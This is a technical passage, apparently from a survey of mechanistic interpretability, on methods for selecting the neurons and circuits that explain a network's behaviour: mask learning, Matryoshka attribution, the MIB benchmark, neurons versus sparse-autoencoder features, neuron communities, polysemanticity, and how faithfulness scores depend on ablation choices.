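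The clusters from NeuCEPT's neurons matched the digits most closely when there were five clusters, as expected. They also consistently showed a difference between the two networks, while those from several gradient methods showed almost none in some layers. In a larger network that separates animals from objects, the number of clusters made less difference. When the researchers added noise to a layer but protected the selected neurons from most of it, NeuCEPT's neurons preserved accuracy better than those from gradient methods in most experiments.

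The clustering test favours NeuCEPT, because a neuron that raises the "even" score equally for all five digits can matter a lot without helping to distinguish them. This difference in aim may also be why NeuCEPT and NeurFlow had only about half of their neurons in common when Cao and colleagues compared them.

CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, was correct in 60.6% of its 1,035 pneumonia predictions. Clustering these predictions by their critical neurons revealed one group of 180 with 91.3% correct and another of 150 with only 36.7% correct. A hospital could use such groups to decide which predictions to check again, even if the selected neurons leave out some important ones.

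Vu and colleagues required a precision of 0.9 to 0.98 for the digit networks, but only 0.6 for CheXNet and 0.4 to 0.8 for the animal-and-object network. At 0.4, more than half of the selected neurons could be false without violating the guarantee. The researchers also combined 50 runs of the selection to get more stable results, but a guarantee for one run does not automatically cover the combined selection.

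### Training a gate for every component

Mask learning asks directly which components preserve the behaviour. Each component gets a gate α between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation with a replacement:

activation = α × normal value + (1 − α) × replacement value

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to preserve the behaviour with as few open gates as possible. The gradient for each gate depends on the current state of the others, so mask learning can account for interactions. In the four-neuron network with a replacement value of 0, the gradient for a's gate is 0 when b's gate is fully open and 1 when b's gate is closed. The gradient for c's gate equals the value of d's gate.

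The gates must end up close to 0 or 1, because an intermediate value leaves it unclear whether a component belongs to the set. The number of open gates is also discrete, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly, and researchers need a smooth substitute.

- **Differentiable binary masking** sets each gate to σ(s/τ), where s is a trainable score and σ is the squeezing function from the soft decision tree. In one version, τ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. A score of 5 then gives a gate of 0.52 at the start and almost exactly 1 at the end. An optional penalty on the average gate encourages small sets.
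- **Edge Pruning**, which Adithya Bhaskar and co-authors published in 2024, adds random noise to each gate, stretches it with the formula 1.2α − 0.1, and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1. A gate of 0.95 becomes 1 and a gate of 0.05 becomes 0. Further terms in the loss push the share of closed gates toward a target, and their weights also change during training.

These techniques have many settings to tune, including the learning rate, the strength of the penalty, and how quickly it is phased in. *Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora and colleagues, describes mask learning as prone to unstable training. It also reports that pushing harder for sparsity improved small circuits but lowered the main benchmark score. A mask trained this way suits only one size of circuit, so covering the full range meant training masks at many sparsity levels, which took about 50 times as much computation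 as the paper's own method.

### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution, published in September 2026, trains one set of scores for circuits of every size. It is named after Russian nesting dolls. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a budget k at random, with every size from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
2. Find the constant that, added to every score s, makes the gates σ(s + constant) add up to k. This operation is called sigmoid top-k.
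3. Run the model on an input with these gates, using activations from a matched input as the replacements.
4. Compute the loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

There is no penalty for size, because the budget already fixes how much the gates can be open in total. Suppose that training on the four-neuron network had produced scores of 2 for a, 1 for c, 0 for d and −1 for b. The gates would be

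| Budget | a | c | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

A larger budget opens every gate further but never changes their ranking. After training, the researchers keep the k components with the highest scores and replace the others completely, so the set for a smaller k is always contained in the set for a larger k.

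The method starts out as a form of integrated gradients. At the first step all the scores are 0, so all the gates have the same value t, which is the budget divided by the number of components. A component's effect at that point is its gradient times the difference between its current value and its value on the matched input. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent and many components, the average first update is proportional to

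∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) × effect(t) dt

minus the average of this quantity over all components. Ordinary integrated gradients counts every point on the path equally, while the factor 6t(1 − t) gives the most weight to gates that are half open. After the first step the gates differ, so the method measures each component's effect in a network where low-scoring components are already mostly replaced.

In the four-neuron network, with 0 as the replacement and the budget treated as continuous, the integral is 1/2 for every neuron. Subtracting the average leaves 0, so the average first update doesn't favour any neuron. Individual updates do, since small budgets favour a and b and large ones favour c and d. But a and b start with equal scores and get equal gradients at every step, so training on this one input can't separate them. Gates of 1/2 for both a and b already bring the first term to its maximum of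 1, and opening one while closing the other wouldn't lower the loss. The same symmetry keeps the scores of c and d equal. The top three neurons are a good set to keep if c and d finish ahead, but not if a and b do.

Real neurons are rarely exact duplicates, and small differences between them can break such ties. But the example shows how training can converge to a poor ordering, even though the impossibility theorem does not apply to the method.

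The choice of optimizer also matters for neurons. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales each component's update by the size of its recent gradients. With its usual settings, the first update depends almost entirely on whether a component's effect is above or below average, not on how far above or below. This made little difference for attention heads and MLP blocks, but for individual MLP neurons Adam did worse than plain gradient descent until Arora and colleagues changed a setting so that the size of the effect influenced the update.

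### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* is a shared benchmark for methods that select components. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The track includes a model-task pair only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 12 pairs.

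For each method, researchers submit a ranking or a series of circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. For each circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a matched input and computes the faithfulness of the logit difference. The main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. Researchers can tune their methods on public data, but the official ranking uses a private test set. On the Mary-and-John task, the private set contains names that do not appear in the public data.

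*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Averaging the scores of several existing methods gave some of the highest CPRs. Another entry chose circuits with integer programming, which optimizes a whole circuit under a size limit instead of adding connections one at a time. It also discarded connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the training data. On the Mary-and-John task with Llama, this entry scored 2.39, against 2.08 for integrated gradients over inputs. Its CMD was usually among the lowest, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it was 0.45, against 0.14 for integrated gradients.

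Matryoshka attribution then took first place on the leaderboard with an entry that ranked the connections between components. Arora and colleagues report that it averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and led on every combination of model and task. When ranking attention heads and MLP blocks instead, the method also had a higher average CPR on the public test set than every alternative they tried.

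| Alternative, ranking heads and blocks | How far its average CPR fell below Matryoshka attribution |
|---|---|
| Replacing one component at a time in the intact model | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.77 |
| Matryoshka attribution without learning | 0.74 |
| Best earlier mask method, trained at many sparsity levels | 0.21 |

Without learning, Matryoshka attribution did about as well as integrated gradients, as the mathematical link between them suggests, so most of the improvement came from training. Older masks could achieve much of that improvement, though far less efficiently: the best of them came within 0.21 and won 2 of the 12 comparisons. The rankings from Matryoshka attribution differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly in where they placed the MLP blocks.

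### What a score of 5.6 means

A circuit that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference, measured relative to the baseline and averaged over circuit sizes, was more than five times the full model's. This happens because the training loss rewards a larger logit difference without limit. The method therefore gains by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer, such as the two opposing heads in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit may suit a researcher who wants a strong circuit for the task, but it is incomplete.

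*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares Matryoshka attribution with a newer method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's public test set, using circuits of attention heads, MLP blocks and the input. Matryoshka attribution still had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, which penalizes overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, which means their average distances from the full model are about 0.24 and 0.92. A distance of 0.92 is poor, since a random ranking of connections had distances between 0.68 and 0.75 in the 2025 competition, though the competition's circuits consisted of different components.

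The lead in CPR therefore held in this comparison, but it does not extend to reproducing the full model. JuntaLearner's results came from single runs without tuning for each task, which makes its advantage on CMD more impressive. Matryoshka attribution kept the advantage that its faithfulness rose at smaller circuit sizes, which overshoot does not explain. All these results use replacements from matched inputs, and Seth and colleagues note that a different ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

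Arora and colleagues criticize CPR themselves. Because faithfulness has no upper limit, very high values at some sizes can make up for low values at others. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, because half of the area comes from circuits that contain between 50% and 100% of the network. A random ordering typically has a faithfulness near 0 at 50% and must reach 1 at 100%, when nothing is missing. The area of that triangle is

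1/2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

so a random ordering earns about 0.25 without finding anything.

They also propose a measure called compactness. For each circuit size, it takes the share of inputs on which the right answer has a higher logit than the matched input's answer. This share can't exceed 1, so overshoot doesn't raise the score. The measure then averages the share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% count for a third of the total and sizes from 50% to 100% for only a tenth.

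Matryoshka attribution has a much smaller advantage by this measure. Arora and colleagues tested it on heads and blocks, connections, individual MLP neurons, and learned features. It had the highest CPR for every type of component, but its compactness was sometimes slightly lower than that of integrated gradients. When they drew small budgets more often during training, its compactness surpassed that of integrated gradients, but its CPR fell. Compactness is the more relevant score for the selection problem, where the aim is a set small enough to study.

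### Whether the best sets can be nested

Matryoshka attribution can only produce nested sets, and the best sets need not be nested. In the four-neuron network they can be. The order a, c, d, b gives y = 1, 1, 2 and 2 as the set grows, which is the highest possible value at each size. A network with three neurons, all at 1, is enough to break the pattern:

y = 0.4e + c × d

| Neurons kept | Best set | y, best set | y, order e, c, d | y, order c, d, e |
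|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {e} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | {c, d} | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | {e, c, d} | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The best single neuron is not part of the best pair, so every nested order does badly at one of these sizes. The better order depends on how much weight each size gets. If sizes 1 and 2 are weighted equally, starting with c and d gives the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. If size 1 gets twice the weight of size 2, as in a logarithmic schedule, starting with e gives the higher average, 0.4 against 0.33. This trade-off arises because c and d are useless without each other, so we should expect it wherever a mechanism needs several components at once.

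Arora and colleagues checked how often this happens by training the two earlier kinds of mask separately at six to nine sparsity levels for each task, with nothing forcing the sets to be nested. For every pair of levels, they measured what share of the smaller set also belonged to the larger one. The average was 97% for differentiable binary masking and 90% for Node Pruning, a version of Edge Pruning that selects whole components. The lowest figure was 80%, for Node Pruning on multiple-choice questions with Llama.

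These figures suggest that nesting makes the selected sets of heads and blocks only slightly worse, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the larger set contains 80% of all components, a random smaller set would on average have 80% of its members inside it. The masks also come from gradient descent, which may find similar sets at neighbouring sparsity levels even when a different set would be better. A stricter test would compare the true best set at each size. Aghilar and colleagues showed that this is possible for ten attention heads, but it is not possible for the neurons of a whole language model.

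## Neurons or learned features as the units to select

Every selection method chooses from a set of candidate units, and the kind of unit affects how many an explanation needs. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the network computes with them. But single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings, so many researchers turned to learned features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that a separately trained model finds. Work from 2026 shows that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features, though it has shown this only for a limited range of behaviours so far.

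### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons like this one are awkward to select because a high score shows that the neuron mattered but not which of its meanings did, and ablating the neuron removes all of them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives superposition as one possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose that two neurons carry three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise:

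z₁ = petals + snouts

z₂ = wheels + snouts

Petals alone produce the activations (1, 0) in the two neurons, wheels produce (0, 1) and snouts produce (1, 1). Later layers can distinguish the three, although each neuron responds to two of them. But petals and wheels together also produce (1, 1), so the scheme works only if the features are rare enough that they seldom coincide.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It turns the list of activations z into a longer list of features f, most of which are 0 on any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

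f = max(0, W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ẑ close to z, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For the two neurons above, the following three features would do:

- petals = max(0, z₁ − z₂)
- wheels = max(0, z₂ − z₁)
- snouts = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1)

Each feature equals 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the other two, so it has one meaning, whereas each neuron had two. But if petals and snouts appear together, the activations are (2, 1) and the features are 1, 0 and 2. The activations rebuilt from those features are (3, 2), and their difference from (2, 1) is the reconstruction error.

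A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of later blocks, which makes it easier to trace a computation through the network.

Researchers have used learned features to find structure they missed when studying individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a single meaning. It also found curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron seemed to cover.

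Learned features also have drawbacks that neurons don't. They require training an extra model, and retraining it if the network changes. Part of the network's behaviour can depend on the reconstruction error, which no feature explains. One concept may split into several narrow features, or a general feature may fail to respond where a more specific one responds instead, so learned features can be polysemantic too. A transcoder is a surrogate for its block and, like any surrogate, can't show which of the block's neurons matter.

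### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits really need more components than feature circuits. They used a benchmark that Samuel Marks and co-authors had built for learned features. It has four sentence templates in which a verb must agree with its subject, and the subject may stand right before the verb or some way off:

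- "The parents" (are)
- "The athlete that the managers" (like)
- "The athlete that the managers like" (does)
- "The secretaries near the cars" (have)

Each sentence has a partner in which the subject changes from singular to plural or vice versa. The metric is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. For each template, the researchers scored components of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs with all other components set to their mean values.

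Their first finding was that earlier comparisons had measured neurons in the wrong place. They had used the MLP outputs, the values a block produces by projecting its neurons' activations back to the width of the residual stream, as the baseline for learned features. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller for similar faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give individual neurons distinct roles. Nothing similar makes individual positions in the output likely to have distinct roles.

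With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as constants in the backward pass, removed this difference. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. The feature circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra component, so the comparison did not put the learned features at a disadvantage.

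Neurons also did well when the researchers computed the scores without the partner sentences. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and close in size to circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Increasing the number of features from about 16,000 to 65,000 in the smaller model made little difference.

Even a small circuit can be hard to read. Arora and colleagues also scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, and the best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

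The individual neurons were partly interpretable. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons active at the subject tended to be in the middle layers and to track whether the noun was plural. Those active just before the verb were mostly in the last layers and tracked the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds positively to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively to what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A description of this neuron that ignores the sign of its response would mix the two meanings.

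### What a sentence template can show

Agreement templates suit this kind of test because the right answer is known and the paired sentences differ in only one respect. The pairing also limits the result to the choice between "is" and "are", so the 200 neurons do not account for the prediction that a verb comes next.

The test sentences come from the same templates as the sentences used for scoring. A neuron that tracks number only in such sentences would still be selected, and the test couldn't show whether it also tracks number in a long legal contract. Grammatical number also has just two values and comes up constantly in English text, which makes a network more likely to dedicate neurons to it. The result shows that neurons can form small circuits, but gives little reason to expect equally small ones for recalling a rare fact or following a long argument.

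### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model has to answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and co-authors had used cross-layer transcoders to study the same question in a different model, and found groups of features for each step.

The researchers used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the sum of the five highest logits as the metric. From the 257 neurons that RelP selected, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that Lindsey and co-authors had found. The researchers tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying a group's activations by a constant, here between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's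 answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

The match is less striking because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knew which groups to look for, and set a separate constant for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 may push it well outside its normal range, so the test is better evidence that a group can control the answer than that it normally does.

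A second test avoids most of these problems. The researchers multiplied the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. Changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") on most of the questions, so its role is consistent even if many other neurons contribute to the answer.

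Their addition experiment shows how badly a neuron's description can fit its role. Using 10,000 problems, they looked for neurons whose RelP score separated sums ending in a particular digit from all others, and repeated this for each digit. One neuron in layer 28 almost always scored higher when the sum ended in 7. Its automatically generated description was about years in discussions of US presidents and historical timelines. Someone who chose neurons for an arithmetic circuit by reading descriptions would probably have left it out.

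### Finding groups without choosing a task

Researchers found all these circuits by starting with a behaviour they had thought to test. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead started by looking for neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together, then asked what those neurons do. Their method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, has four steps.

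1. Run the model on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each, score every neuron by the size of its activation times gradient, with the log probability of the model's top prediction as the metric. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Build a graph of neurons, and link two neurons if the same prompts credit both much more often than chance predicts.
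3. Divide the graph into communities, meaning groups of neurons with strong links to each other. Repeat this at six settings that favour larger or smaller groups, and pool the communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on another ten million prompts.

The comparison with chance in the second step matters because some neurons score highly on many prompts. If two neurons each get credit on 1% of ten million prompts, both will get credit on about 1,000 of the same prompts by chance. The researchers also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which was among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts.

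NeurFlow groups neurons that respond to similar image patches, whereas this method groups neurons that influence the same predictions. It also makes selection easier, because the researchers test only groups identified from the data instead of searching all possible sets.

In the four-neuron network, y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, the graph would link c and d but not a and b. Activation times gradient credits both c and d when both are on. It never credits a and b together, because their gradients are 0 when both are on, and when only one is on, the other's activation is 0. Two perfectly redundant neurons would therefore never be linked directly, and could end up in the same community only through their links to other neurons. Neurons that are only partly redundant can still appear together, because each keeps a small score and only needs to be among the top five in its layer.

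### Three tests for a community

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, their difference is the KL divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. If a model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

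Shilov and colleagues run each test within a chosen set of layers and set the ablated neurons to zero at the last token.

| Test | What they ablate in those layers | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons except the "always on" ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" ones | At least 0.7 |

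Without the third test, a community could pass the second just because its layers don't matter for that prompt. A community that passes all three accounts for what those layers contribute to the prediction, but not for the attention heads or the MLP blocks in other layers. Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small that zero ablation can exaggerate damage, which would make the necessity tests easier to pass and the sufficiency test harder.

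### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential" with the community and "crucial" without it.

The community's core consists of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", which they chose without checking whether the community was active. Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six core neurons plus four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

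Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers did less damage (a median of 3.15) than removing only the community. This suggests that some of the other neurons promote the wrong words when nothing counteracts them.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They ablated all other neurons in the six layers except the "always on" ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the community.

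| Community neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron barely changes the prediction, even if it is the one in layer 14, which is by far the strongest individually. Removing the three in layers 5, 12 and 14 together badly disrupts it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace each other. The case resembles that of neurons a and b, but it involves more neurons and the redundancy is less exact.

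The neurons in layers 5 and 14 are enough to preserve the behaviour, but they don't fully explain it. Ablating those two neurons produces a divergence of only 0.65, just below the threshold that Shilov and colleagues use for necessity, because the other four neurons compensate for much of the loss.

Other communities are less redundant. One seven-neuron community copies a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised its mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

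### How much of the model the communities cover

For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, some community explains the contribution of at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% when one community has to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Small communities account for much of this coverage, since the share for at least one layer is still 6.7% when communities are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128.

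Some of this coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups. In a separate experiment with about a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes the same. They also tried other ways to score the neurons.

| How they formed the communities | Prompts with at least one layer explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
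| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled neurons | 2.91% |

The real communities cover more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so the groups are meaningful. But the shuffled communities still cover nearly 3%, perhaps because a single strong neuron sometimes accounts for most of a layer's contribution. Such chance coverage should be rarer when a community has to explain twelve layers at once. The table also shows that communities based on strong activation did no better than shuffled ones, so strong activation is a poor guide to importance.

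The covered prompts mostly involve simple behaviours. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 communities from one of the six settings. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of these communities and 31% of the prompts they covered. Grammar made up only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts. Retrieval and computation, which include recalling facts and arithmetic, made up 3% of the covered prompts. This is fewer than 2 in 1,000 of all held-out prompts, because this setting covered under 6% of them. Some labels may be wrong, but the imbalance is large.

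In the remaining 90% of prompts, predictions may depend on many neurons with small effects, in which case learned features might describe them more compactly. The paper suggests that a network may reserve neurons for frequent computations that need a precise answer, such as closing a parenthesis, but does not test this. Frequent behaviours are also the easiest for its method to find.

Coverage of 10.3% doesn't set an upper limit on how much of the model small groups of neurons can explain, because the method also misses computations that such groups may well perform. It examines only the last token, so it can't find a group that reads a number at one position and uses it at another. At each setting, it puts every neuron in just one community, although a neuron may belong to several mechanisms. A prompt also can't count as explained if the model makes the same prediction without the tested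 layers, which could happen through self-repair or because attention heads do most of the computation. Adding settings would hardly help, since all 14 that were tried covered only 10.37%.

A fair comparison would run the same search and tests on transcoder features, with the same prompts. If features covered far more of the remainder than neurons did at similar group sizes, that would be strong evidence for selecting features instead.

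### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

The case for neurons would be stronger if fewer of them were polysemantic than researchers had thought. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the best-known examples. He helped describe the cat-and-car neuron in 2020 and now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes suppress it.

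Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches into related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

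As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, those figures are not directly comparable with the result of his 2023 project at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The models differ, and so do the standards for counting a neuron as understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL itself.

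Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has helped develop both sparse autoencoders and transcoders, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He is also concerned that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. These objections are serious because almost any mixture can seem to have one meaning if the description is broad enough.

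Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a more precise test. They examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", the first word of "John the Ripper" and the name of the Gospel's author. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

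This partly answers the concern that a score doesn't show which of a neuron's meanings mattered. On any one input, a neuron usually contributes one concept, even if it contributes another elsewhere. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person may be able to interpret each one, but a short list would leave out much of the fact's representation.

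Researchers also disagree about how long the list would have to be. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Its main test of sparsity, as summarized in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), used a model that sends each token to a few of its "expert" sub-networks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

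The pseudonymous author applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. These counts could be too high because both studies kept the most active neurons. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, selecting neurons by activation alone worked much worse than selecting them by activation times gradient.

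## Testing whether the selected neurons are the right ones

In the four-neuron network y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, with all four neurons at 1, the sets {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} are both perfectly faithful. A researcher who finds only one of these sets would be wrong to conclude that the omitted neuron plays no part. The faithfulness score doesn't expose this mistake, because it shows only that the set can produce the output.

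### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ties are in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and an output that should be 1 when exactly one input is on. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer.

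They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit their activations. Circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could implement it. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and they found 159 different ways in total to map the two onto neurons.

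The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so there may be fewer ways to explain each task when a network learns many. A network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

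These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so some of the 85 circuits probably contain others. Keeping only the smallest circuits would remove this duplication, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one explanation. Sparsity also can't decide between the two best sets in the four-neuron network, because they are the same size.

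Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a behaviour may not need a unique explanation. This depends on the kind of control. For example, switching off the first term of y requires knowing about both a and b.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the same kind of variety in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, a prompt repeats a sequence of five tokens, and the model has to produce the token that followed the sequence the first time. The researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times on fresh data for each combination of five models and five kinds of prompt, producing 75 circuits. Four kinds of prompt used tokens from different frequency ranges, and the fifth used a mixture.

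In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of prompt. Yet the circuits performed almost identically. A circuit's accuracy on data from another run averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on data from its own run. In the four larger models, the connections that ACDC selected for at least three of the five kinds of prompt achieved nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

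A single run therefore can't show which connections the model needs. The title's claim of "one mechanism" also goes further than the evidence. The study scored connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so some neurons within a block could still handle rare tokens while others handle common ones. The paper acknowledges that it did not test for this.

### Scores that depend on the test

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Suppose each of the four neurons is on for half of the inputs, so its mean activation is 1/2. The table gives the faithfulness of two sets of neurons when all four neurons have an activation of 1.

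| Set kept | Others replaced with 0 | Others replaced with their mean |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {c, d} | 1/2 | 1 |

The sets are equally good when we replace the neurons outside each set with zeros. Replacing them with their means instead makes {c, d} look perfect, even though it leaves out the whole first term, because a and b are each set to 1/2 and still add up to the cap of 1.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how large this effect can be in practice. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again but varied three choices:

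- whether the replacement was a mean or an activation from another prompt
- whether they ablated whole components or single connections
- whether they ablated at every token position or kept the circuit's components only at the positions where it uses them

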